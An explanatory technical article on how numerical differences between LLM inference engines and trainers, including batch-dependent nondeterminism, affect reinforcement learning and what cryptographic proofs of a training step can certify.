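# Numerical mismatch between inference engines and trainers, and what a proof of reinforcement learning can certify

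## What a reinforcement learning step computes and what a proof of it states

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the trainer updates the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that determine what it generates) to make text like the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use it late in training to improve how well a model follows instructions or solves math and coding problems.

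A cryptographic proof of training would let a developer convince an outsider that it trained a model as declared, without revealing the weights or data. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the goal as certifying that the updated weights come from running the declared procedure on the declared data. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the computation, which is difficult to give for reinforcement learning because in practice two different programs, the inference engine and the trainer, compute the same model.

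### One training step

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, call it *s*, the network outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, *z*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

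A step starts by fixing the current weights, θ. A program then samples responses. It computes the probabilities for the next token, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Each sampled response is called a rollout. The reward for a rollout may come from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, or from checking the final answer against a known solution, which gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

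A raw reward is a noisy training signal, since a reward of 1 means little on a question the model nearly always gets right. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced, the expectation comes from a group of *G* responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

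Suppose one response in a group of four is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the program divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G* when computing the standard deviation, the result is 0.5, and the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5. If all four answers are wrong, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is why *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) lists a small stabilizing constant among the method's parameters. Either convention works in practice, but the statement being proved must specify which one is used and the value of the constant.

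The advantages now have to become a change in the weights. Let *R*(*y*) be the reward of response *y*. The average reward is the sum over all possible responses of *p*(*y*)*R*(*y*), and since the gradient of log *p* equals the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible response. But the factor *p*(*y*) in front makes the sum an average over responses that the model itself would produce, so a batch of rollouts gives an estimate of it. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average alone. The result is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its loss for a response of *T*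 tokens as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The derivation assumes that the responses are drawn from the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm. Training is on-policy when this assumption holds.

Sampling is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, commonly one to four. After the first of them the weights have moved, and the rollouts now come from a slightly older model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and GRPO handle this with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one:

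$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), from the documentation of a widely used open-source training library, gives 0.2 as the typical ε. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.25 to 0.35, its ratio is 1.4, the clipped term caps it at 1.2, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains an extra network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average. The original GRPO also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. On the first gradient step, the old and new weights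 are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as REINFORCE's.

The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss by backpropagation, and an optimizer (typically AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight) uses the gradient to update the weights to θ′. The next step starts from θ′.

### Two programs for one model

Sampling and gradient computation use separate programs for efficiency, though the mathematics doesn't require it. A reasoning model may need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer, and it produces them one after another, so generation becomes the bottleneck. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one slow answer in a batch can leave most of the hardware idle if sampling and training take turns. Common open-source setups therefore run the two at the same time on separate graphics processors (GPUs).

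The sampler is an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. It uses its memory for the weights and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each token. The trainer, for example FSDP or Megatron, already has the whole response and can process all its tokens in one pass, but it must also hold gradients, optimizer averages and the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Engineers tune the two programs' kernels (the GPU routines for operations like attention or matrix multiplication) for these different jobs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the example of FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels that inference engines commonly use and training engines cannot.

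The sampler and the trainer load the same weights and implement the same formulas, but they compute slightly different next-token distributions, *q* and *p* respectively, after the same preceding text. The difference between *q* and *p* at identical weights is the numerical discrepancy. It comes from differences in kernels, precision and how the work is split across GPUs. Even one engine's results can shift with how many requests it handles at once, because this can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Policy lag is a separate effect that occurs in systems that sample and train at the same time, where the sampler may still hold older weights.

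The discrepancy makes the PPO ratio ambiguous, since either the inference engine or the trainer could supply the old probability. If the trainer recomputes it, the ratio starts at 1, but the denominator comes from a program that did not sample the tokens. If the inference engine supplies it, the denominator is the true sampling probability, but the ratio no longer starts at 1. Li's documentation describes both modes.

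### Proofs, with one small example

A prover holds a secret matrix *W* with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For the public vector *x* = (4, 5), the product *Wx* is *y* = (13, 15). The prover wants to convince a verifier that *y* is correct without revealing *W*.

The prover first publishes a commitment *c*, a short value computed from *W* and a secret random number. The commitment hides *W* and binds the prover to it. *PoCoFL* (2026) measures binding by the probability that an attacker opens one commitment to two different messages. The statement is the public claim, here the triple (*c*, *x*, *y*). The witness is the private data that makes the statement true, here *W* and the random number. The relation links the two by requiring that *c* is a commitment to *W* with that random number and that *Wx* = *y*.

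Without the commitment, the claim would be worthless, because for any nonzero *x* and any *y*, some matrix takes *x* to *y*. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving properties of trained language models, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, so the trainer cannot tune the weights to the test.

Three properties make a proof system useful. Completeness means an honest prover with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The statement itself can still reveal information. For example, anyone who sees *x* and *y* learns that four times the first entry of *W* plus five times the second is 13.

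This form of soundness is a little too weak for the example. Some commitment schemes hide the matrix so completely that any value *c* could be a commitment to any matrix, given the right random number. With such a scheme, "there exists a suitable *W*" is always true. Proof systems for machine learning therefore usually aim for knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must possess a valid witness. *ZKBoost* (2026) requires this of its proofs of training.

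A verifier can check a product without redoing it by testing it against a random vector. Most practical systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, so results wrap around at that prime, which is 101 in this example. Once the prover has fixed *c* and *y*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* = (7, 20). The prover returns *u* = *rW* = (14, 67), with evidence that *u* matches the commitment (a zero-knowledge version also masks *u*). The verifier then compares *u*·*x* with *r*·*y*. Both are 391, which is 88 modulo 101. If the prover had claimed *y* = (13, 16), *r*·*y* would be 411, or 7 modulo 101, and the check would fail. A false *y* passes for exactly one in 101 random vectors, and a large enough prime makes that chance negligible. Sum-check, which Liang and colleagues use for the matrix products inside a language model, extends the same idea to much larger sums.

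### Rounded numbers and whole numbers

GPUs use floating-point numbers, usually in one of three formats, rather than integers modulo a prime. A floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of binary digits, so GPUs round almost every result to fit.

| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, fraction | Gap between 1 and the next larger number |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 |
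| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 |

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In BF16, 1 plus 0.003 rounds to 1, because the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and 1 plus 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding whole numbers modulo a prime gives the same total in any order.

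Most systems therefore rewrite a neural network before proving anything about it. Liang and colleagues multiply each value by a public scale, round it to a whole number and reduce it modulo the prime. At a scale of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95, which stands for 0.371. Multiplying two such numbers squares the scale, so the computation has to divide and round again, and the proof has to show that the remainder lies in the allowed range. Functions such as the exponential in softmax become lookups in a public table. The result is an integer model that approximates the network that ran on the GPU.

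How closely the version inside the proof matches the original depends on the design. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built such proofs for reward models of 1 to 8 billion weights. When judging which of two responses was better, the version inside the proof agreed with the original 93.5 to 99% of the time. *VRMaaS* states explicitly that its proofs verify the configured whole-number execution rather than the floating-point run.

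A proof system can also encode floating-point operations faithfully, including rounding, but Liang and colleagues avoid this because of the overhead. The theoretical paper *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs proofs for layered arithmetic circuits in which the prover and verifier both compute with rounding. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within a small distance of the exact answer, and with high probability rejects any result beyond a larger distance. The counting argument behind soundness is the difficult part. A wrong answer modulo a prime almost never passes a random check, but with rounding it may leave only a small error, which a cheating prover can shrink a little in every round.

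### The training step as a statement

An on-policy step can now go into the same form as the matrix example. The public part holds commitments to the old weights θ and the new weights θ′, along with the scoring rule and the settings of the update. The witness holds the weights, the rollouts, the random numbers behind them and the optimizer's averages. The claim has three parts:

1. Sampling: these tokens are a random draw from the model with weights θ.
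2. Scoring: these rewards are what the declared rule returns for those tokens.
3. Update: θ′ is what the declared update returns, given the rewards and the model's log-probabilities for those tokens.

Scoring is the least troublesome part of the step. Comparing a final answer with a known one is easy to prove, and Liao and colleagues produced complete proofs for a learned reward model in 50 to 206 seconds per request. Their experiments also show that a proof guarantees only what its statement covers. They wrapped an ordinary proof of inference for use in a paid scoring service, and it stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the details of the service, because the proved relation did not include those details.

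The update claim resembles what earlier work on proofs of training covers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) treats a training step as a deterministic function from weights, optimizer state and data, including random seeds, to the next weights and optimizer state. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) claims that an accepted proof implies batches, activations and optimizer states that satisfy the declared training program, "under quantization/approximation tolerances". Proving training steps is slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of an image network far smaller than a language model, and they prove only the loss that the finished weights reach.

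They also remark that PPO and GRPO change the loss but not the network. That is right for the update claim. In ordinary fine-tuning, though, the training text is given, and the prover need not explain where it came from. On-policy reinforcement learning adds the sampling claim, that the model being trained generated the text. The derivation of the gradient depends on this claim.

The sampling claim and the update claim both refer to "the model", but the sampler drew the tokens from *q* and the trainer took the gradient of log *p*. An integer model inside the proof would define a third distribution, close to both but generally equal to neither. A relation must specify which of these computations "the model" refers to in each claim.

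## When the same prompt gives different outputs: batch-dependent arithmetic

The next-token distribution *q* should depend only on the weights and the text so far, but on a busy server it also depends on how many other requests the GPU is handling. The sampling claim in a proof therefore does not specify a single distribution.

The effect is easiest to see with random sampling turned off. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so low values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the engine always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but often it doesn't, even when people run an open-source engine on their own hardware. Horace He traced the cause in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on the website of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

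### Adding the same numbers in a different order

The earlier BF16 example showed that rounding makes the order of additions matter. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the result. He's post gives an extreme case, in which 0.1 disappears next to 10²⁰:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

GPUs change how the terms of a sum are grouped whenever they split it between cores, and this can change the rounded result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1242. One core adding from left to right gets 1234, rounds it to 1230, loses the other two 4s in the same way and ends at 1230. Two cores can finish sooner by splitting the work. One adds 1230 and 4 and rounds to 1230, the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8, and their total of 1238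 rounds to 1240.

Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although their exact sum is zero. Each entry of a matrix product is also a floating-point sum, often with thousands of terms.

### Server load as a hidden input

Non-associativity explains why adding numbers in different orders gives different results, but not why the order changes from one request to the next. Engineers often attribute the change to concurrency. A GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times, so if each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order varies from run to run.

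To test this idea, Horace He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Modern kernels rarely need atomic adds, because a batch usually contains enough separate sums to give each core its own. A kernel that does split a sum across cores can still combine the pieces in a fixed order. According to He, the forward pass of a language model (the computation from tokens to logits) typically contains no atomic adds. The backward pass of FlashAttention, a common attention kernel, does use them.

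The batch size varies with the load on the server, because an inference engine groups whatever requests are waiting. Kernels divide their work according to the shape of their input, so a different batch size can change the order in which they add numbers. Horace He multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, first alone and then together with the other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect, because its partial sums reach about a billion before they mostly cancel. But the discrepancy was the same on every run, so nothing about the GPU was random. Outputs seem random to a user because the user can't see or control who else is using the server.

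Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found the same pattern in unmodified vLLM. A request's results could change with the number of other requests in its batch, but never with their text. When the engine read a prompt in one pass (prefill), the effect disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the choice of kernel stops changing at that size. When it generated one token at a time (decode), some adjacent batch sizes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew.

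Cankaya wants an outsider to be able to check what a distrusted operator computed, and proposes recording the batch size. This takes one integer per forward pass, and a verifier who knows the batch size, hardware and software can reproduce every bit. In the relation being proved, the batch size becomes part of the witness or the public statement. The sampler is then a function again, with the batch size as an argument in addition to those in its mathematical definition.

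### What a batch-invariant kernel does differently

He's remedy makes the arithmetic for each request independent of the batch. Operations that treat each number separately need no change, but three operations in a language model add numbers together, and each needed its own fix.

RMSNorm rescales a token's vector by its root mean square, which takes one sum per vector. The batch-invariant kernel gives each vector to a single core, so the order within each sum stays the same whatever the batch size. With a large batch, each core handles several vectors in turn. With a small batch, the kernel leaves some cores idle, whereas a normal kernel would split each vector among several cores.

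Matrix multiplication works on tiles, small rectangles of the output, with each core doing all the additions for its own tile. When there are too few tiles to occupy every core, libraries split each sum across cores, a technique called Split-K. They may also switch to a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply and add small blocks of numbers at once, and each instruction can add in a different order. He compiled a kernel with one configuration for every shape, and it ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

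Attention is harder because it also sums over all the earlier tokens, and the engine may hold some of those in its cache while it computes others afresh. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens need three blocks and 48 new ones need two, for a total of five. The same 128 tokens computed together need four. He therefore writes the new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel runs, so that the layout is always the same.

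For long texts, the kernel must also split the sum over earlier tokens, because one core would take too long. Engines usually choose the number of pieces based on the GPU's current load, for instance four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. Horace He instead fixes the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 regardless of load.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

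To measure the effect on real text, Horace He sampled 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

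The split came late because rounding noise can only change the chosen token when the two best candidates are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often near-ties occur over 2.6 million positions. The top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other in log-probability at about 1% of positions, and within 0.001 at roughly one in 10,000. Below 0.1, the share of positions where noise could flip the token falls in proportion to the noise, so ten times more precision gives ten times fewer flips, and only exact equality removes them all. After one flip the two completions contain different text, so everything that follows can diverge too.

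Making outputs exactly equal slows inference, though published figures vary a lot. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, He's 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. SGLang's developers built the same kernels into their engine, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of its three attention kernels. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging. Mixed traffic makes the slowdown worse, since all requests in a batch share the kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with ten ordinary requests whose throughput fell by 56% when an eleventh request that needed determinism was added.

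A lower-latency approach keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch shape. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch invariance from position invariance, a weaker property that lets a request move to another slot in the batch without changing its result, provided the batch shape stays the same. Most ordinary matrix kernels already have position invariance. An engine that pads every batch to one fixed shape can therefore give repeatable results if it also handles the few kernels that lack this property. In tests on two Qwen3 models, *BlockLock* (2026) reports that an approach of this type added 5.4 to 6.9% latency, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency. Unlike batch invariance, this guarantee holds only for the fixed shape.

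### Four properties that people call determinism

| Property | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run repeatability | Program, GPU model, whole batch | Only the time of the run |
| Batch invariance | Program, GPU model, the request | The other requests and how the engine schedules them |
| Equality across hardware or tensor-parallel sizes | Program, the request | The GPU model, or how many GPUs share each layer |
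| Equality with another program | Weights and tokens | The software |

#### Run-to-run repeatability

Inference engines mostly give identical results when a run is repeated under the same conditions. Cankaya fixed the GPU model, software versions, number format and batch size, and found differences of exactly zero between runs, even on separate GPUs of the same model rented from two cloud providers. The exceptions were some models that store their weights as low-precision integers. For one version of Qwen3-8B, the log-probabilities changed between identical runs, and Cankaya traced this to atomic adds in one kernel.

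The strictest test of repeatability is in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which describes a company's service that lets a verifier rerun a disputed request and compare the output byte by byte. On two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the team ran a benchmark of 1,000 prompts and computed a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes) over each prompt, its logits and its tokens. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs. Faulty memory unexpectedly introduced randomness during testing, and the team dealt with it by turning on error correction. The listed test conditions vary the machine and the number of GPUs but not the batch size. So although the kernels are also meant to be batch-invariant, the matching hashes are evidence of little more than repeatability on one type of GPU.

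Training can be made repeatable too. LMSYS reports two independent GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves. Getting identical curves required deterministic settings in the trainer and an older version of FlashAttention, because the newer version had no deterministic backward pass.

#### Batch invariance

LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B by sending the same prompts in 50 trials under different batching. In normal mode, with the FlashInfer attention kernel, one prompt produced 4 distinct outputs at varying batch sizes. A harder test, with prompts cut from one long text at different lengths, produced up to 18 distinct outputs. The deterministic mode produced only one distinct output in every test.

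Counting distinct texts can miss small numerical differences, because two runs can choose the same tokens with slightly different logits. A trainer that uses the sampler's probabilities needs the logits to agree. A year later, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared every bit of the logits. Its tests varied the batch, cut prompts into chunks of different sizes, reused cached text, and compared decode with prefill over the same tokens. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison, as did SGLang's deterministic mode with the FlashAttention 3 kernel. With another attention kernel, written in the GPU language Triton, SGLang matched on all 296 batch comparisons but on only 3 of 384 decode-prefill comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, each of these modes failed some comparisons in every category.

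Qin and colleagues interpret the failures as limits of scope, not necessarily as bugs. But a developer still can't infer batch invariance from a setting's name, because invariance also depends on the model and kernel. Their engine, Vosti, selects kernels based only on the model and GPU, so the choice doesn't change with the batch. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they support this result with a machine-checked proof that assumes some components, such as the compiler, are correct.

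#### Equality across hardware or tensor-parallel sizes

When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷ and none of the hashes matched. They therefore require operators and verifiers to use the same GPU model, which each request specifies.

Some of the mismatch comes from the hardware. Tensor cores round in ways that NVIDIA does not document, and the details change between generations. Cooper and colleagues computed matrix products without tensor cores, using only instructions whose rounding follows a published standard, in an order that depends only on the shape of the problem. The products were bit-identical on the A100, L40S and H100. They did not change the attention kernel, where the H100 differed from the other two by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the first layer. As a result, the final margins between the top two tokens matched the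 H100's exactly at only 9.6% of positions, compared with 98.4% between the A100 and the L40S. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic, between 31 and 100% of problems gave different text on at least one pair of GPU models, depending on the language model and the benchmark.

The same prompt can also give different outputs because the Llama 3.2 template inserts the date into it. Their experiments that ran past midnight were therefore comparing different inputs.

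Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices among several GPUs, and the number of GPUs sharing a layer is the tensor-parallel size. For some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum and the group then adds the parts, so changing the size changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran prompts under twelve settings, combining tensor-parallel sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with three batch sizes. With fixed random seeds, Qwen3-8B running on ordinary vLLM produced an average of 12 distinct outputs per prompt on a set of competition problems. He's batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87.

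The remaining number of distinct outputs is close to the maximum of eight that simple counting predicts. On one GPU, the kernels gave the same output at all three batch sizes. They also did so on two GPUs, where there are only two partial sums to add and *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* even with rounding. That makes one output for each of these GPU counts. On four or eight GPUs the batch size mattered again, which allows up to three outputs for each count. LMSYS likewise limits SGLang's guarantee to one or two GPUs. But the output on one GPU differs from the output on two, so an engine can be batch-invariant on both and still compute two different functions. Zhang and colleagues got a single output in all twelve settings with kernels that add in a fixed tree-shaped order.

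#### Equality with another program

None of this makes a sampler agree with a trainer. If the sampler always adds the earlier numbers 1230, 4, 4 and 4 in two halves, and the trainer always adds them from left to right, each program returns the same result on every run, in any batch, and on every GPU that rounds by the same rule. But the sampler's result is 1240 and the trainer's is 1230.

Qin and colleagues call an engine deterministic if requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce identical logit bits and tokens, up to the length of the shorter output. They note that an engine that returned the same wrong logits every time would satisfy this definition, so determinism doesn't ensure that the sampler computes the right function.

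SGLang running Llama3.1-8B with the Triton kernel passed every batch test, but its decode and prefill results differed in 381 of 384 comparisons. A sampler uses decode, and a trainer does something close to prefill. The mismatch with a trainer is larger still, because a trainer usually has different model code as well as different kernels.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a case in which vLLM and FSDP disagreed despite using identical Qwen3-8B weights in BF16. At temperature 0, vLLM wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but where vLLM wrote "that", FSDP's most probable token was a colon followed by a line break. To make the two programs agree bit for bit, the researchers had to use the same model code and kernels in both and also fix the order of addition inside the kernels. When Zhang and colleagues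 used only batch-invariant kernels, a gap remained between vLLM on four GPUs and FSDP.

Horace He points out that a trainer can't match a sampler bit for bit if the sampler's own results vary between runs, so the sampler must first be batch-invariant, or at least record the shape of each batch. His group then extended the matching to the trainer and ran reinforcement learning with no measurable divergence between the two.

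A check like EigenAI's therefore covers only part of a training step. A verifier who reruns the sampler and gets matching hashes has confirmed how the tokens were generated. But different software computes the log-probabilities used in the gradient, and the hashes would still match if those were wrong.

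## How far the sampler's probabilities lie from the trainer's

The gap between a sampler's probabilities and a trainer's has to be measured. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to it in a post that August. They loaded the same Qwen2.5-32B weights into vLLM and FSDP and compared the probabilities they gave the same tokens. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. A gap that large makes training off-policy when it is meant to be on-policy.

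### The error on one token and its two parts

For a sampled token *a* after the text *s*, the error is the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's:

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log q(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A positive δ means the trainer gives the token a higher probability than the sampler did. The logarithms are natural, so δ is measured in nats. When δ is 0.01 nats, *p* is about 1% larger than *q*, and when δ is 1 nat, *p* is about 2.72 times as large.

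Li, Zhou and Lan separate numerical discrepancy from policy lag in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The trainer loads the weights θ_old that the sampler used and computes the probability of the same token with its own code. Subtracting and adding this third log-probability splits the error:

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{\log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{policy lag } \ell_t} + \underbrace{\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log q(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy } e_t}$$

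Policy lag is the change in a token's log-probability when the trainer's weights change, and numerical discrepancy is the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities at the same weights. Suppose the sampler drew a token with probability 0.24, the trainer gives it 0.25 at the same weights, and the trainer gives it 0.30 at its current weights. The total error is log(0.30/0.24) = 0.223, of which log(0.30/0.25) = 0.182 is policy lag and log(0.25/0.24) = 0.041 is numerical discrepancy. The two parts add up exactly because the 0.25 cancels, and computing it requires one extra forward pass.

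Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tracked both numerical discrepancy and policy lag. One sampler used the current weights, stored in the 8-bit format FP8, and its error stayed near 0.02 nats per token for the whole run. Another sampler kept the initial weights, stored in BF16, throughout. Its numerical discrepancy stayed below 0.001, while its policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold.

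The lag grows because the trainer keeps updating its weights. To first order, a token's lag is the total weight change since the last copy to the sampler, multiplied by the gradient of that token's log-probability. Copying the new weights to the sampler therefore resets the lag to zero, but the numerical discrepancy remains. When Li and colleagues gave the sampler weights that were both old and in FP8, the discrepancy was the same size as with FP8 alone.

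### Gaps that come from settings and bookkeeping

Some of the gap developers see in practice comes from causes other than rounding. Li and colleagues list several, and each needs a different fix.

Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold. In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler drops the last token and rescales the others to 0.731 and 0.269. If the trainer still uses 0.665 for the first token, its log-probability is off by log(0.665/0.731) = −0.094, even with exact arithmetic.

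The probability an engine reports for a token can also differ from the one it used to draw the token, because the engine may report it before applying steps such as top-p. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM's engine could not directly return the probabilities after these steps, and they patched it to do so.

If the sampler passes text instead of token numbers, the trainer has to split that text into tokens again, and this retokenization can produce different tokens. For example, the sampler might have generated "12" as the tokens "1" and "2", while the trainer encodes it as the single token "12". The trainer then computes the probability of a token that was never sampled. Passing token numbers directly avoids the problem.

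Some systems drop responses before training because of their reward, or postpone long ones to keep the hardware busy, which leaves too many short ones in the current batch. The batch is then no longer a fair sample from *q*, although δ can still be zero on every token, so a proof that checked only token probabilities would not detect the filtering.

Software bugs can also look like numerical discrepancy. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trainer that packed several responses into one sequence. When it fell back to a different attention kernel, tokens could attend to neighboring responses, which corrupted the trainer's log-probabilities. The researchers noticed because the median of log(*p*/*q*) was far from zero under every training method they tried, whereas rounding alone gives a median close to zero.

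### Typical and extreme errors

When the sampler has the trainer's current weights and matching settings, most errors are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* plots the mean and the largest absolute δ in every batch of a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, with vLLM as sampler and FSDP as trainer. The mean stays small, but the largest error can come close to 1.0. Each batch holds 64 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so that error is the largest among up to about half a million tokens.

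A moderate error can change the text. In the BF16 trace of Qwen3-8B where vLLM generated "that" and FSDP ranked a colon first, the two programs gave nearly identical results at most other positions. At this one, FSDP gave the colon a probability of 56% (a log-probability of −0.577), so it gave "that", vLLM's top choice, at most 44%.

The best-documented average difference comes from distillation, a form of training in which a fixed teacher model scores every token that a student model writes. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with 7 billion weights as the student. Unmodified vLLM 0.19.1 generated the responses in BF16 at temperature 1 without top-p, and FSDP recomputed their probabilities. The average of log *q* − log *p* over 200 training steps was 0.0008 nats per token. Distillation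 computes the advantage differently from reinforcement learning, but this average only measures the difference between the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens.

The average of log *q* − log *p* over sampled tokens is positive because the sampler draws a token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *q* to *p*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. For small errors, the average is about half the mean squared error, so an average of 0.0008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04 nats in either direction, or a 4% difference in probability.

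Over a long response, the positive average adds up:

$$5{,}000 \times 0.0008 = 4 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^4 \approx 55$$

For a typical 5,000-token response, the sampler's probability is about 55 times the trainer's, a log ratio of about 4 nats. If the token errors are independent, the log ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of about 2.8 nats. Responses in this study averaged 7,538 tokens, which gives about 6 nats and a factor of about 400. Someone who could compute both distributions would need only a few responses to tell which program had written them. A proof that the tokens came from *p* would then certify a false statement, although the two programs differ by only a few percent on a typical token.

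Part of this gap may exist inside vLLM itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues had the BF16 engine generate 32 responses and then score them again, and the average difference was 0.00057. Their setup differed in using an untrained student and a small sample, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they fit the earlier finding that an engine's decode and prefill results can differ.

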